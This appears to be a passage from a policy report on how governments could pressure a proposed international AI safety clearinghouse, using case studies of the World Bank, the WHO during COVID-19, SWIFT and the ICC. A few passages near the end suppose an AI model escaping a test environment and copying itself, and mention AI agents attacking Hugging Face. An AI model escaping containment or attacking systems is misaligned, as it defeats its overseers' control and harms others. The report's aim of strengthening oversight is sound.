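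Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, explains why governments care so much about these posts. At the IAEA and the OPCW, boards of member states decide whether a country has broken its obligations, while the secretariats run the monitoring, analyse the results and warn the boards. The head of a secretariat therefore has little power to punish but a good deal of influence over which suspicions the board hears about and when.

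Governments may also choose an ally as director from the start. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to experts in international organisations, partly to gain more control over bodies they distrust. A clearinghouse would need a director who can understand a technical report, so an unqualified loyalist could harm it even without leaking secrets.

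### A ranking that changed before publication

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Some governments reformed their laws to improve their rankings. The 2018 edition, published in October 2017, ranked China 78th, the same as the year before, although the staff's draft had ranked it 85th.

In September 2021 the Bank published an inquiry by WilmerHale, an American law firm it had hired, into the changes made between the two versions. When those changes were made, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. China was a large shareholder, and its officials had repeatedly complained to the Bank's leaders about its ranking. According to WilmerHale, staff first considered changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's results to China's, and then altered China's data on starting a business, legal rights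 for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. The altered data moved China up seven places.

WilmerHale wrote that aides to the Bank's president, the American Jim Yong Kim, had pushed for changes to the method, presumably on his instructions. It also wrote that Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian who was then the Bank's chief executive, and her adviser Simeon Djankov had pressed for specific changes to China's data. The Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* the day WilmerHale's findings came out.

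Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings and said that she had only asked staff to check their work. Her lawyer complained that WilmerHale had told her she was a witness, not a subject of the inquiry. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the inquiry a "hatchet job". The IMF's executive board met eight times on the matter and decided in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show that Georgieva had played an improper role. It kept her in the post.

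The evidence for the alteration is much stronger than the evidence about who ordered it. The Bank's review found in December 2020 that China should have been 85th. WilmerHale's account of Georgieva's part relies heavily on interviews about conversations three years earlier. The IMF board found this evidence insufficient but did not clear her. No published evidence shows that a Chinese official asked for a particular number to be changed.

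This is the most worrying case in the section for a clearinghouse, because China did not need a national at the head of the Bank. The Bank's leaders wanted the support of a large shareholder, and staff who knew this found technical reasons to improve China's result. Each change on its own looked like a legitimate choice of method. Assessing a dangerous AI capability also involves many choices of method, such as how many attempts to give the model and what score counts as a pass. A secretariat negotiating next year's budget with the developer's home state could arrive at a lower danger rating without anyone lying.

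### A catalogue with one payer

Funding can also stop abruptly. Security teams around the world rely on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that a company in Japan and a government office in Brazil know they are discussing the same flaw. The US government pays MITRE, an American non-profit, to run the catalogue. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. After a night of public alarm, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended the contract by 11 months.

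The catalogue kept running, and there is no evidence that Washington threatened it to get an entry changed. The near-lapse came during wide cuts to federal spending and may simply have been a late decision. It still had effects abroad. Members of the catalogue's board announced a new foundation to run it independently of any single government, and in May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which EU law had already required. Competing catalogues protect users against a sudden closure, but they make it harder to tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw.

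An AI safety clearinghouse would be more fragile than the CVE programme. The CVE catalogue is public, so somebody else could copy it and continue the work. If a clearinghouse closed, nobody could lawfully take over its confidential reports without the contributors' consent, and the staff who understood them would leave. The reports would still be on its servers, with less money to protect them.

Having several payers would reduce the danger but not remove it. The United Nations limits any one state's share of its regular budget to 22 per cent. A clearinghouse with the same limit might have 40 employees and spend 80 per cent of its budget on salaries. If a member state paying 22 per cent stopped, as the United States did when it left the WHO, and the clearinghouse could not cut its other costs, it would have to cut its salary bill by 27.5 per cent, or about 11 people. If that state had been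 paying 40 per cent, the clearinghouse would lose half its staff. The director would know this when deciding whether an alert about the state's largest AI company was ready to send, even if the state had never mentioned money.

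## When one state controls the facts: the WHO and COVID-19

A state can also influence an organisation it neither leads nor mainly funds, if the organisation can get the facts only from that state. In January 2020 the United States was the WHO's largest donor, and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was Ethiopian. Yet for most of that month the WHO praised China's openness about a new virus while its experts complained in private that China was telling them very little.

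This can happen without anyone being disloyal. An organisation with no power to inspect needs data from the state where the event is taking place. Its staff fear, often with good reason, that public criticism would end the access they have, so they praise the state or keep quiet about what is missing. Other governments and the press do not hear any private complaints, so they take the organisation's statements for its own findings, when it may only be repeating what the state chose to tell it.

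### From the first alert to the emergency declaration

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, in central China, sent local hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases of unknown cause. The notices leaked, and the WHO heard of the outbreak by three routes the next day, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO after seeing media reports. The WHO's monitoring system picked up a translated news article from ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks. The WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission about 27 cases.

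In an April 2020 timeline, the WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster. In June the WHO (2020) replaced that timeline and wrote that its own China office had found the commission's statement on the commission's website. The first version credited China with a notification that, according to the second, it had not sent.

The WHO asked for details on 1 January, and two days later Chinese officials reported 44 cases and no deaths. On 5 January the WHO alerted all its members and advised precautions against respiratory infections. It added that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people, based on preliminary information from China.

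By then several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, which other countries needed to develop tests. A private company had most of it by 27 December, and three state laboratories had all of it by 5 January. On 3 January China's National Health Commission had issued a confidential order forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. The Associated Press reported this in *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), which drew on interviews, internal documents and leaked recordings of WHO meetings.

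On 8 January officers at an airport in Thailand stopped a woman from Wuhan who had a fever. By the next day a Thai scientist, Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, had decoded part of her virus, but she could not confirm what it was because China had published nothing to compare it with. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published a genome online before the authorities did, and Supaporn found a complete match. Health officials temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory the following day, and the state laboratories then published their own sequences. The Associated Press estimated that about 600 people caught the virus during the week in which the state laboratories withheld the genome.

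The WHO gave two different messages on 14 January. Maria Van Kerkhove, the epidemiologist who became its technical lead on COVID-19, told reporters that limited transmission between people was "certainly possible". Hours later the WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. Critics have faulted the WHO for the tweet ever since, although it attributed the finding to China. Also on 14 January, China's top health official told colleagues in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

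The WHO's emergency committee, 15 independent experts who advise the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met on 22 and 23 January. China had by then confirmed 557 cases, 17 of them fatal, and was sealing off Wuhan. The members split evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. Several thought it too early, partly because the rules allowed only a full emergency or none, and the committee asked for an intermediate level of alert (WHO, 2020). Tedros accepted the advice and did not declare an emergency.

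On 28 January Tedros met Xi Jinping in Beijing, bringing a list of information requests that WHO staff had prepared. Xi agreed to admit an international team of experts. Back in Geneva, Tedros called China's commitment "incredible" and reconvened the committee. On 30 January it recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day. There were then 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Beijing did not give the team final approval until 9 February.

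### What WHO staff said in private

Throughout January, the WHO thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately". The China Project's *COVID-19* (2020) recounts that Tedros tweeted his appreciation of "the transparency authorities have demonstrated" on the day he met Xi.

In the recordings, by contrast, Van Kerkhove told colleagues in the week of 6 January, "We're going on very minimal information." Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were passing on news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. On 8 January The Wall Street Journal reported the discovery of a new coronavirus before the WHO had announced it, which one senior official said made the organisation look "doubly, incredibly stupid". Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, complained that two or three weeks into the outbreak the WHO did not know the patients' ages, sexes or locations.

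Ryan wanted to put more pressure on China. He reminded colleagues that in September 2019 the WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania for withholding details about suspected Ebola cases, and said the organization had to be consistent. Other staff worried that pressing China would lose them access or get Chinese scientists into trouble. China also wanted to approve information before the WHO passed it to other countries, but the WHO refused. Galea said that agreeing would have been incompatible with the WHO's responsibilities.

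The Associated Press withheld the recordings and transcripts from the WHO to protect its sources, and the WHO would not answer questions without them. So nobody outside the news agency can check how representative the quotations are. But the WHO did not deny that the meetings took place, and the complaints fit the dates when data arrived.

### What the rules allowed without China's consent

The WHO's powers come from a binding treaty, the *International Health Regulations* (IHR 2005). A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency, and must keep supplying details such as laboratory results and case numbers. The WHO may also use unofficial reports, but must ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to give a first reply.

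Two provisions let the WHO act against a state's wishes. If the state declines an offer of a joint risk assessment, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger is serious enough. The director-general must consult the state before declaring an emergency but does not need its agreement. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general takes the matter to the emergency committee and then decides. Tedros could therefore have declared an emergency over Xi's objection. The WHO could also have told other governments plainly that China was not supplying the data it had asked for.

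Other rules encouraged caution. The WHO generally had to keep what a state told it confidential until it had declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease was spreading across borders, although the Thai case of 13 January arguably met the second condition. The WHO was much less free to investigate than to speak. It had no right to send inspectors to Wuhan, take samples or demand hospital records, and the regulations contain no penalty for a state that fails to report.

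Member states amended the WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* in 2024. The amendments changed "may" to "should" in the provision on the WHO sharing information when a state refuses to cooperate, but they did not create a right to inspect. They also created a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm, rather than the intermediate level the committee had asked for in 2020.

The new rules took effect on 19 September 2025, except in the few countries that had rejected them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank. The United States rejected them, although it had proposed its own amendments in 2022, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* notes.

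### The charge of capture and the defence

Since the spring of 2020, American officials have accused the WHO of serving China. That April, the State Department said the WHO had chosen "politics over public health", according to Spotlight Nepal (2020). In July, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave and complained of the WHO's "alarming lack of independence" from China, according to The Wire Science. In January 2026, the US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026) alleged that the WHO had delayed declaring an emergency and had praised China despite evidence that China was underreporting cases and suppressing information.

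Officials in Taiwan, which is not in the WHO because Beijing objects, say that they warned the WHO in an email on 31 December of a disease that could spread between people, and that the WHO ignored the email. In the email, which The Hindu published, they mentioned at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, wrote that the Chinese authorities did not believe these were SARS and that the patients were in isolation, and asked the WHO for any information it had. In response to the accusation, the WHO pointed out that the email did not mention transmission between people.

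Taiwan's CDC concedes in *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO* (2020) that it could not state directly that the disease was spreading between people. It argues that any health professional would have understood the danger because the email said that patients had been isolated and used the words "atypical pneumonia", which people in China commonly use for SARS. The WHO replied only that it had forwarded the email to experts.

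The email added little to what reached the WHO by other routes that day, since Taiwan had also learned of the cases online. Taiwan's next steps are stronger grounds for criticizing the WHO. The WHO had little information, but Taiwan, whose information was no better, chose the more cautious interpretation. On the day of the email, it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, assuming the disease was contagious. In mid-January it sent experts to the city and concluded that the virus spread between people.

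The WHO's defenders argue first that it had little power to compel states. It also warned governments on 5 January, published a package of guidance between 10 and 12 January, and said publicly on 14 January that human-to-human transmission was possible. When it declared an emergency, no deaths were known outside China. In its reply to the American withdrawal, the WHO (2026) maintained that it had shared all the information it had, quickly and transparently, and that it was impartial towards all its members. That account is hard to reconcile with the recordings. The WHO may well have passed on the data it received, but it did not tell the public how much it was still waiting for.

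Several experts defended the praise as a way of keeping China talking. Ali Mokdad, of the University of Washington, thought faster action by China and the WHO could have saved more lives, but that a confrontational WHO might have received no information at all. Adam Kamradt-Scott, of the University of Sydney, said China might have expelled the WHO, though he thought Tedros's continued defence of Beijing had damaged the organisation's credibility.

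The praise got the WHO some access but not much data. A WHO team visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, and a joint mission of 25 Chinese, foreign and WHO experts toured China in February. But the genome came out because Zhang published it. Information remained sparse throughout February, according to the Associated Press' *Recordings reveal WHO's analysis of pandemic in private* (2020), and Van Kerkhove said the WHO lacked the detail to say which measures had worked. Nobody can know what a blunter approach would have achieved, but Tedros could have taken a middle course by thanking China for the genome and adding that the WHO was still waiting for patient data.

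The November 2020 recordings also weaken the idea that the WHO was protecting China in particular. Its scientists privately called some countries' handling of the virus "an unfortunate laboratory to study the virus", but did not publicly criticise those countries either. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, told the Associated Press that an aggressive stance towards member states would have had repercussions for Tedros.

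The WHO's rebuke of Tanzania suggests that it was less cautious with a weak member. So it probably deferred to members that could hurt it, of which China was the most important in January 2020. That falls short of capture by China. Tedros's critics note that Ethiopia, where he had been foreign minister, has borrowed heavily from China. But Van Kerkhove is American and Ryan is Irish, and they too kept their complaints private. The bias had more to do with who held the data than with the officials' nationalities. Similarly, the World Bank's staff altered China's *Doing Business* score under a president who was not Chinese.

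The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response criticised the WHO without accusing it of favouring China. It judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, and that the WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. It attributed much of the problem to the regulations, which it thought constrained rapid action. The panel said it did not intend to assign blame to anyone, so the lack of a finding of capture does not show that the WHO was free of it.

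The virus was spreading fast during the eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration. Chinese data reported by the Associated Press suggest that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, more than tripling every week on average. Yet most governments did little even after the declaration, and the panel called February "a lost month". An earlier alarm would probably have helped mainly the few countries that were ready to act on it.

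### The search for the origin

In May 2020 the WHO's members asked it to help find the source of the virus. The WHO then negotiated terms of reference with China under which Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, foreign experts would review and build on them, and China would have a say in who those experts were. The terms were already settled by November, when an American official complained that the WHO had not shared the criteria for the mission with other countries, according to the health policy organisation KFF.

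Seventeen foreign and 17 Chinese experts worked together in Wuhan in early 2021. The foreigners asked for the raw records of 174 patients from December 2019 and received summaries. The joint report, which the WHO published in March, called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", although the team had spent only a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the obvious laboratory to examine because it studied similar viruses. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, told Danish television that August that the Chinese experts had at first wanted to leave the laboratory theory out. He said they agreed to include it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it.

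This is the clearest example in the affair of a state shaping a conclusion rather than only delaying data. Readers of the report would have taken "extremely unlikely" as the verdict of 34 scientists, without knowing how they had negotiated it.

Tedros was much more critical this time. On the day the report came out, he said that the experts had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States and Britain, also criticised the study. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase with audits of Wuhan's laboratories, but China rejected the proposal.

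China had closed the subject long before the WHO criticised it, so the episode does not prove that criticism ends access. In 2024 the Associated Press' *Toxic* reported that the Chinese government had frozen meaningful research into the virus's origins in the first weeks of the outbreak, even though the WHO was then praising China rather than criticising it.

A new WHO advisory group took over the question. In March 2023 it discussed genetic data from samples that Chinese scientists had collected at Wuhan's seafood market in early 2020. The data showed that animals susceptible to the virus had been there. In WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the group called for the immediate release of all related data.

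The group's main report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus had passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. When the report came out, the WHO said China had not shared the information it had requested, which included hundreds of early genetic sequences, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive* quotes the group's chair as saying that China had provided the sequences but not the rest. Tedros's account matched the WHO's written one, so the quotation may be a slip.

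China's National Health Commission rejected parts of the report as "false information based on subjective speculation" and said that China had shared its data, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Other governments also held back information. Tedros said that they had intelligence reports on the virus's origin, which the WHO had requested without success, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. For that reason, he said, a laboratory leak remained possible. When the United States complained in 2026 that the WHO had rejected the idea of a man-made virus, it did not mention his statements.

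The 2025 report is more useful than the 2021 joint study because readers can see what information the experts lacked. The 2021 study gave a confident verdict on laboratories whose records its experts had not seen.

### The American withdrawal

In January 2021, President Biden cancelled Trump's first attempt to leave the WHO. Trump signed a new order on 20 January 2025, and the United States declared its exit complete on 22 January 2026. The secretaries of state and health said in HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio* that "nations hostile to American interests" had driven the WHO's agenda.

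Whether the United States has legally left the WHO is in dispute. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it had paid what it owed. It has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, so the WHO does not treat the exit as binding, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina’s Withdrawal*. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported that in May 2026 the members agreed to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid.

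The United States has, in practice, left the WHO, recalling its staff and stopping its payments. HHS's *Fact Sheet* puts those payments at an average of $111 million a year in dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions. Together they made up about a fifth of the WHO's budget for 2024–2025. The WHO cut its planned budget for the next two years from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and was still $1.7 billion short, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. China had promised an extra $500 million over five years.

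The United States left the WHO because it thought China had too much influence, and by leaving it increased China's share of the money and the votes. A clearinghouse could fall into the same spiral even if the original suspicion were wrong.

### Reports from AI laboratories

A clearinghouse would usually learn about an incident inside an AI company from that company or its government, and would have no right to investigate on site. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment in Shanghai, and the laboratory tells its ministry, which forbids it to tell anyone else. The clearinghouse would then depend on what the Chinese government chose to share, roughly as the WHO did on 5 January 2020. The same could happen in California if the US government classified the details.

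Delays can start below the leadership. Several people told the Associated Press that researchers at China's disease control agency had wanted to publish their own papers first. A company's safety team might likewise know about an incident for weeks while lawyers and product managers argued over how to word the report.

If a clearinghouse wrote in an alert that "the company has found no sign that the model copied itself to other computers", busy officials in other countries would take this to mean that nothing had escaped. People misread the WHO's tweet of 14 January even though it named its source, so an alert should also state what the clearinghouse has checked for itself and which questions the company has not answered.

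But some of the WHO's difficulties would be smaller for a clearinghouse. No foreign doctor could examine the patients in Wuhan, whereas anyone can test an AI model after its release. A clearinghouse would also send most of its alerts in confidence, so its director could tell members about missing data without publicly humiliating anyone. Nor would the director have to praise a laboratory at a press conference.

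Other difficulties would be worse for an AI clearinghouse than for the WHO. The virus crossed borders, so a Thai laboratory could identify it without China's permission. Hugging Face could likewise report what had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But a dangerous test result, or an escape that a company contained in time, leaves nothing for an outsider to find. A clearinghouse would depend most on companies for news of their unreleased models, where the most serious incidents will probably happen first.

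China also had a treaty obligation to report promptly, while an AI company would probably report voluntarily and could stop after an alert it disliked. The clearinghouse would have more sources than the WHO had in Wuhan, since there are several leading laboratories and one might report what another concealed. But if every Chinese laboratory needed Beijing's permission to report, the clearinghouse would in effect have only one Chinese source, however many companies signed up. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness.

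The founders could remove the director's discretion over when to criticise. A rule might require the clearinghouse to tell all members when a laboratory in any country has not answered a question within 48 hours. The director would then avoid Ryan's problem of having rebuked Tanzania but not China, because the notice would go out automatically and nobody could read it as a deliberate insult. Some laboratories would surely refuse to join on those terms, and the founders would have to decide whether those laboratories' reports would have been worth having.

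## What a host government can do

Even a clearinghouse with honest contributors and loyal staff needs an office in some country, and the government there has powers over it that no other member has. It decides who may enter the country, its courts can give orders to the companies that run the clearinghouse's servers, and its police guard the street outside. A headquarters agreement is a treaty that limits how the host may use these powers, but the organisation can do little on its own if the host interprets it differently.

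### Visas and entry

Refusing visas is a host government's mildest tool and the easiest to use. The 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States bars American authorities from obstructing travel to the UN's New York headquarters by members' representatives, UN officials or people the UN has invited, regardless of the US government's view of their governments.

In November 1988 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the General Assembly's upcoming debate on Palestine. Shultz called Arafat an accessory to terrorism and argued that the UN headquarters agreement let the United States keep out people who threatened its security. The UN's legal counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, told a UN committee that the refusal violated the agreement, while the State Department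 called its decision "firm and final", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Arabs Push for U.N. Move to Geneva* (1988). The General Assembly passed a resolution agreeing with Fleischhauer, but the United States replied that it saw "no basis for changing our decision", according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*.

The Assembly then voted 154 to 2 to move the debate to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. He was given unlimited time and the United States ten minutes, according to *Arafat to Speak As UN Talks Shift to Geneva Today* (Wilkie, 1988). The visa refusal was popular at home, though, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that 61 senators had endorsed it. The United States was somewhat embarrassed, and the UN had to move a debate across the Atlantic.

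The 1947 agreement provides for arbitration, but the United States refused to take part in it in another 1988 dispute. Congress had passed a law to close the PLO's observer office at the UN, and the UN asked for arbitration. In April the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to take part, and it still refused. An American judge ended the dispute in June by ruling that Congress had not clearly meant to override the agreement. The government did not appeal, and the office stayed open. The founders of a clearinghouse should find out whether judges in a possible host country will apply a treaty against their own government.

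In August 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse or revoke visas for Palestinian officials before that year's General Assembly. The decision affected about 80 people, including Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, but exempted staff of the Palestinian mission in New York. Washington justified it partly by citing the Palestinians' cases at international courts. The news agency IPS reported that DAWN, a campaign group, cited the 1947 agreement and the Arafat precedent in opposing the decision. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

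Video is much cheaper than moving to Geneva and works well for a speech, which is public anyway. It would not help an analyst who has to read a file on a machine with no internet connection. If a host refused that analyst a visa, or took five months to process it, the analyst's compartment would lack a reader, and the host could blame a backlog. A host is most likely to delay citizens of its rivals, whose presence makes those rivals trust the clearinghouse.

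### Legal orders for data

A host that may not search an organisation's archives can still send an order to a company that stores them. The archives' inviolability should let the company refuse, but in practice the company may have to obey in secret, and the organisation then has no chance to object. Under a 2018 law, American providers must hand over data in response to a valid order even if the data are stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

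The best-documented case of such an order concerns SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based near Brussels. Banks use it to send each other payment instructions, which usually name the payer, the payee, their banks and the amount. SWIFT is a private body and has no headquarters agreement. In case of disaster, it kept each message at two data centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia, and deleted it after 124 days. It carried about 2.5 billion messages in 2005, so the Virginia centre would have held roughly 850 million at any time, including payments from one European bank to another.

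After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded this data from SWIFT through administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval. SWIFT could have challenged them in court but chose to negotiate conditions. The Treasury received large blocks of messages and could search them only for people or accounts with a suspected link to terrorism. SWIFT's own staff could watch the searches and stop them, and an outside firm audited the system. The Treasury had issued 64 subpoenas by the time The New York Times and other newspapers disclosed the programme in June 2006. SWIFT had told the central banks that oversee it about the programme but had not told its customers.

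In September 2006, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying with US Treasury subpoenas for its data. The commission took a milder view when it closed the case in 2008, but for two years SWIFT faced a US order to hand over the data and a Belgian finding that it should not have done so. SWIFT responded by building a third data centre, in Switzerland. From the beginning of 2010, it kept messages between European banks only at its Dutch and Swiss centres, where the subpoenas could not reach them.

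The Americans lost this data for only seven months. The programme had produced leads for European police too, and European governments wanted it to continue. They signed an interim agreement with Washington on 30 November 2009, one day before a new EU treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. The Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A revised agreement took effect on 1 August 2010. It requires the Treasury to send each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible before SWIFT hands over any data. The Treasury may search the data only when it has reason to suspect terrorism, and European overseers in Washington can block a search.

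The checks were weak in practice. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the requests were too vague to assess but that Europol had approved them anyway. In 2013 news reports based on Edward Snowden's documents alleged that the NSA had also been tapping SWIFT directly. The Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the European Commission found no evidence that Washington had broken it.

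Still, moving the data did some good. The Treasury had been issuing subpoenas that few people knew about, and afterward it worked under a published treaty that a parliament had already rejected once. A clearinghouse that keeps a backup abroad is better protected against fire, but it also becomes subject to a second host government, possibly one with which it has no headquarters agreement.

### Watching a hub and cutting others off from it

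SWIFT is one of the main examples in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to join where most others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and agencies capable of using that authority. It can watch the hub's traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

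The subpoenas were used for surveillance, but governments later also pressed SWIFT to cut off banks. In March 2012, after American legislators had threatened SWIFT with sanctions, the EU forbade it to serve Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran. When the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions in 2018, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, although it is a Belgian company and the EU opposed the American measures. The United States could bring this about because SWIFT and the banks that own it could not risk losing access to the American financial system.

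Because a clearinghouse would be a hub for reports and alerts, its host government could read its files to learn which laboratories were in trouble. The host could also cut off a rival country by forbidding the clearinghouse's local suppliers to carry alerts there, or by using export controls to classify the alerts as technology that must not be sent there. A country that lost access would stop sending reports, so the host would learn less. This gives a host some reason for restraint in ordinary times, but in a crisis over Taiwan, a government might well decide that denying its rival a warning was worth more than the rival's reports.

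The idea explains why a state can do these things but is much less useful for predicting when it will. A new clearinghouse with a dozen members would also be a weak chokepoint, because its members could telephone each other directly.

### Suppliers and banks: the International Criminal Court

The UN's agreement commits American authorities to help keep the headquarters supplied with electricity, water and telephone lines on fair terms. It was drafted in 1947, long before cloud software, and later agreements do little to guarantee digital services, whether the host or anyone else provides them. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has learned how much this matters because of pressure from the United States, which is neither its host nor one of its members.

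President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in February 2025, starting with its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Americans who provide money, goods or services to a sanctioned person can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, and that his British bank accounts were blocked.

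Microsoft disputes part of this. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end the service. When an MP objected that Microsoft "had to follow" the sanctions, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court could switch its own users on and off, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026).

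In both versions, Khan lost his email account because of the sanctions, but they differ over who disabled it. Microsoft's version is plausible because a customer's own administrators normally control its accounts, but Milward did not tell the MPs what would have happened to the rest of the court's contract if the court had refused to disable Khan's. German press reports describe a legal theory at Microsoft that it merely provides a platform and that customers must decide whom to admit. Even under that theory, a clearinghouse whose supplier had to obey a foreign government might end up disconnecting its own director to save everyone else's email.

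Uncertainty about the sanctions rules slowed the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court (ICC) for some months, but investigations continued, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info by Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading. Some early coverage exaggerated the damage, such as heise online's *Criminal Court*, which described the court in 2025 as virtually paralysed. According to Thorne's article, the prosecutor's office managed its evidence with software from a Chicago company and stored it with one in Boston, and staff made backups in case Microsoft had to withdraw. A court official estimated that more than 90 per cent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the beginning of 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026).

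On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, made emergency arrangements for health insurance and banking, and paid staff months in advance, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The software change took most of a year. European suppliers also fear American penalties, and ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026).

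The United States sanctioned the court itself on 9 October 2026. The measures will freeze its American assets and bar Americans from supplying it, but Washington delayed them for 180 days, until 7 April 2027, to allow talks. The court's bank, ABN Amro, is Dutch, and the Dutch state is its largest shareholder. But *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the bank's clearing division, which settles share trades, has a large American business and made a profit of €298 million in 2025. Washington could fine, prosecute or sanction the bank if it kept serving the court. So a host government may be unable to keep an organisation's account open, even if it wants to protect the organisation and partly owns its bank.

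The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission in November to apply it to the measures against the court. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute, doubts that this would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. The French oil company Total left Iran even though the EU extended the statute to the American sanctions on Iran in 2018. Sexton would prefer Dutch guarantees for companies that keep serving the court.

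Washington has a legal argument against the ICC as well as power over it. The court claims jurisdiction over anyone who commits certain crimes on a member's territory, including citizens of countries that never joined. In a commentary for EJIL: Talk!, *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), Marc Weller traces the American objection to the old principle that no state can be made subject to an international tribunal without its consent. He answers that any state may try foreigners for the gravest crimes and that states can pool this power in a court. Sanctions bypass this dispute, because Washington wins if the court runs out of suppliers, whichever argument is stronger. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised a campaign "to dismantle the ICC, piece by piece", until it no longer threatened Americans.

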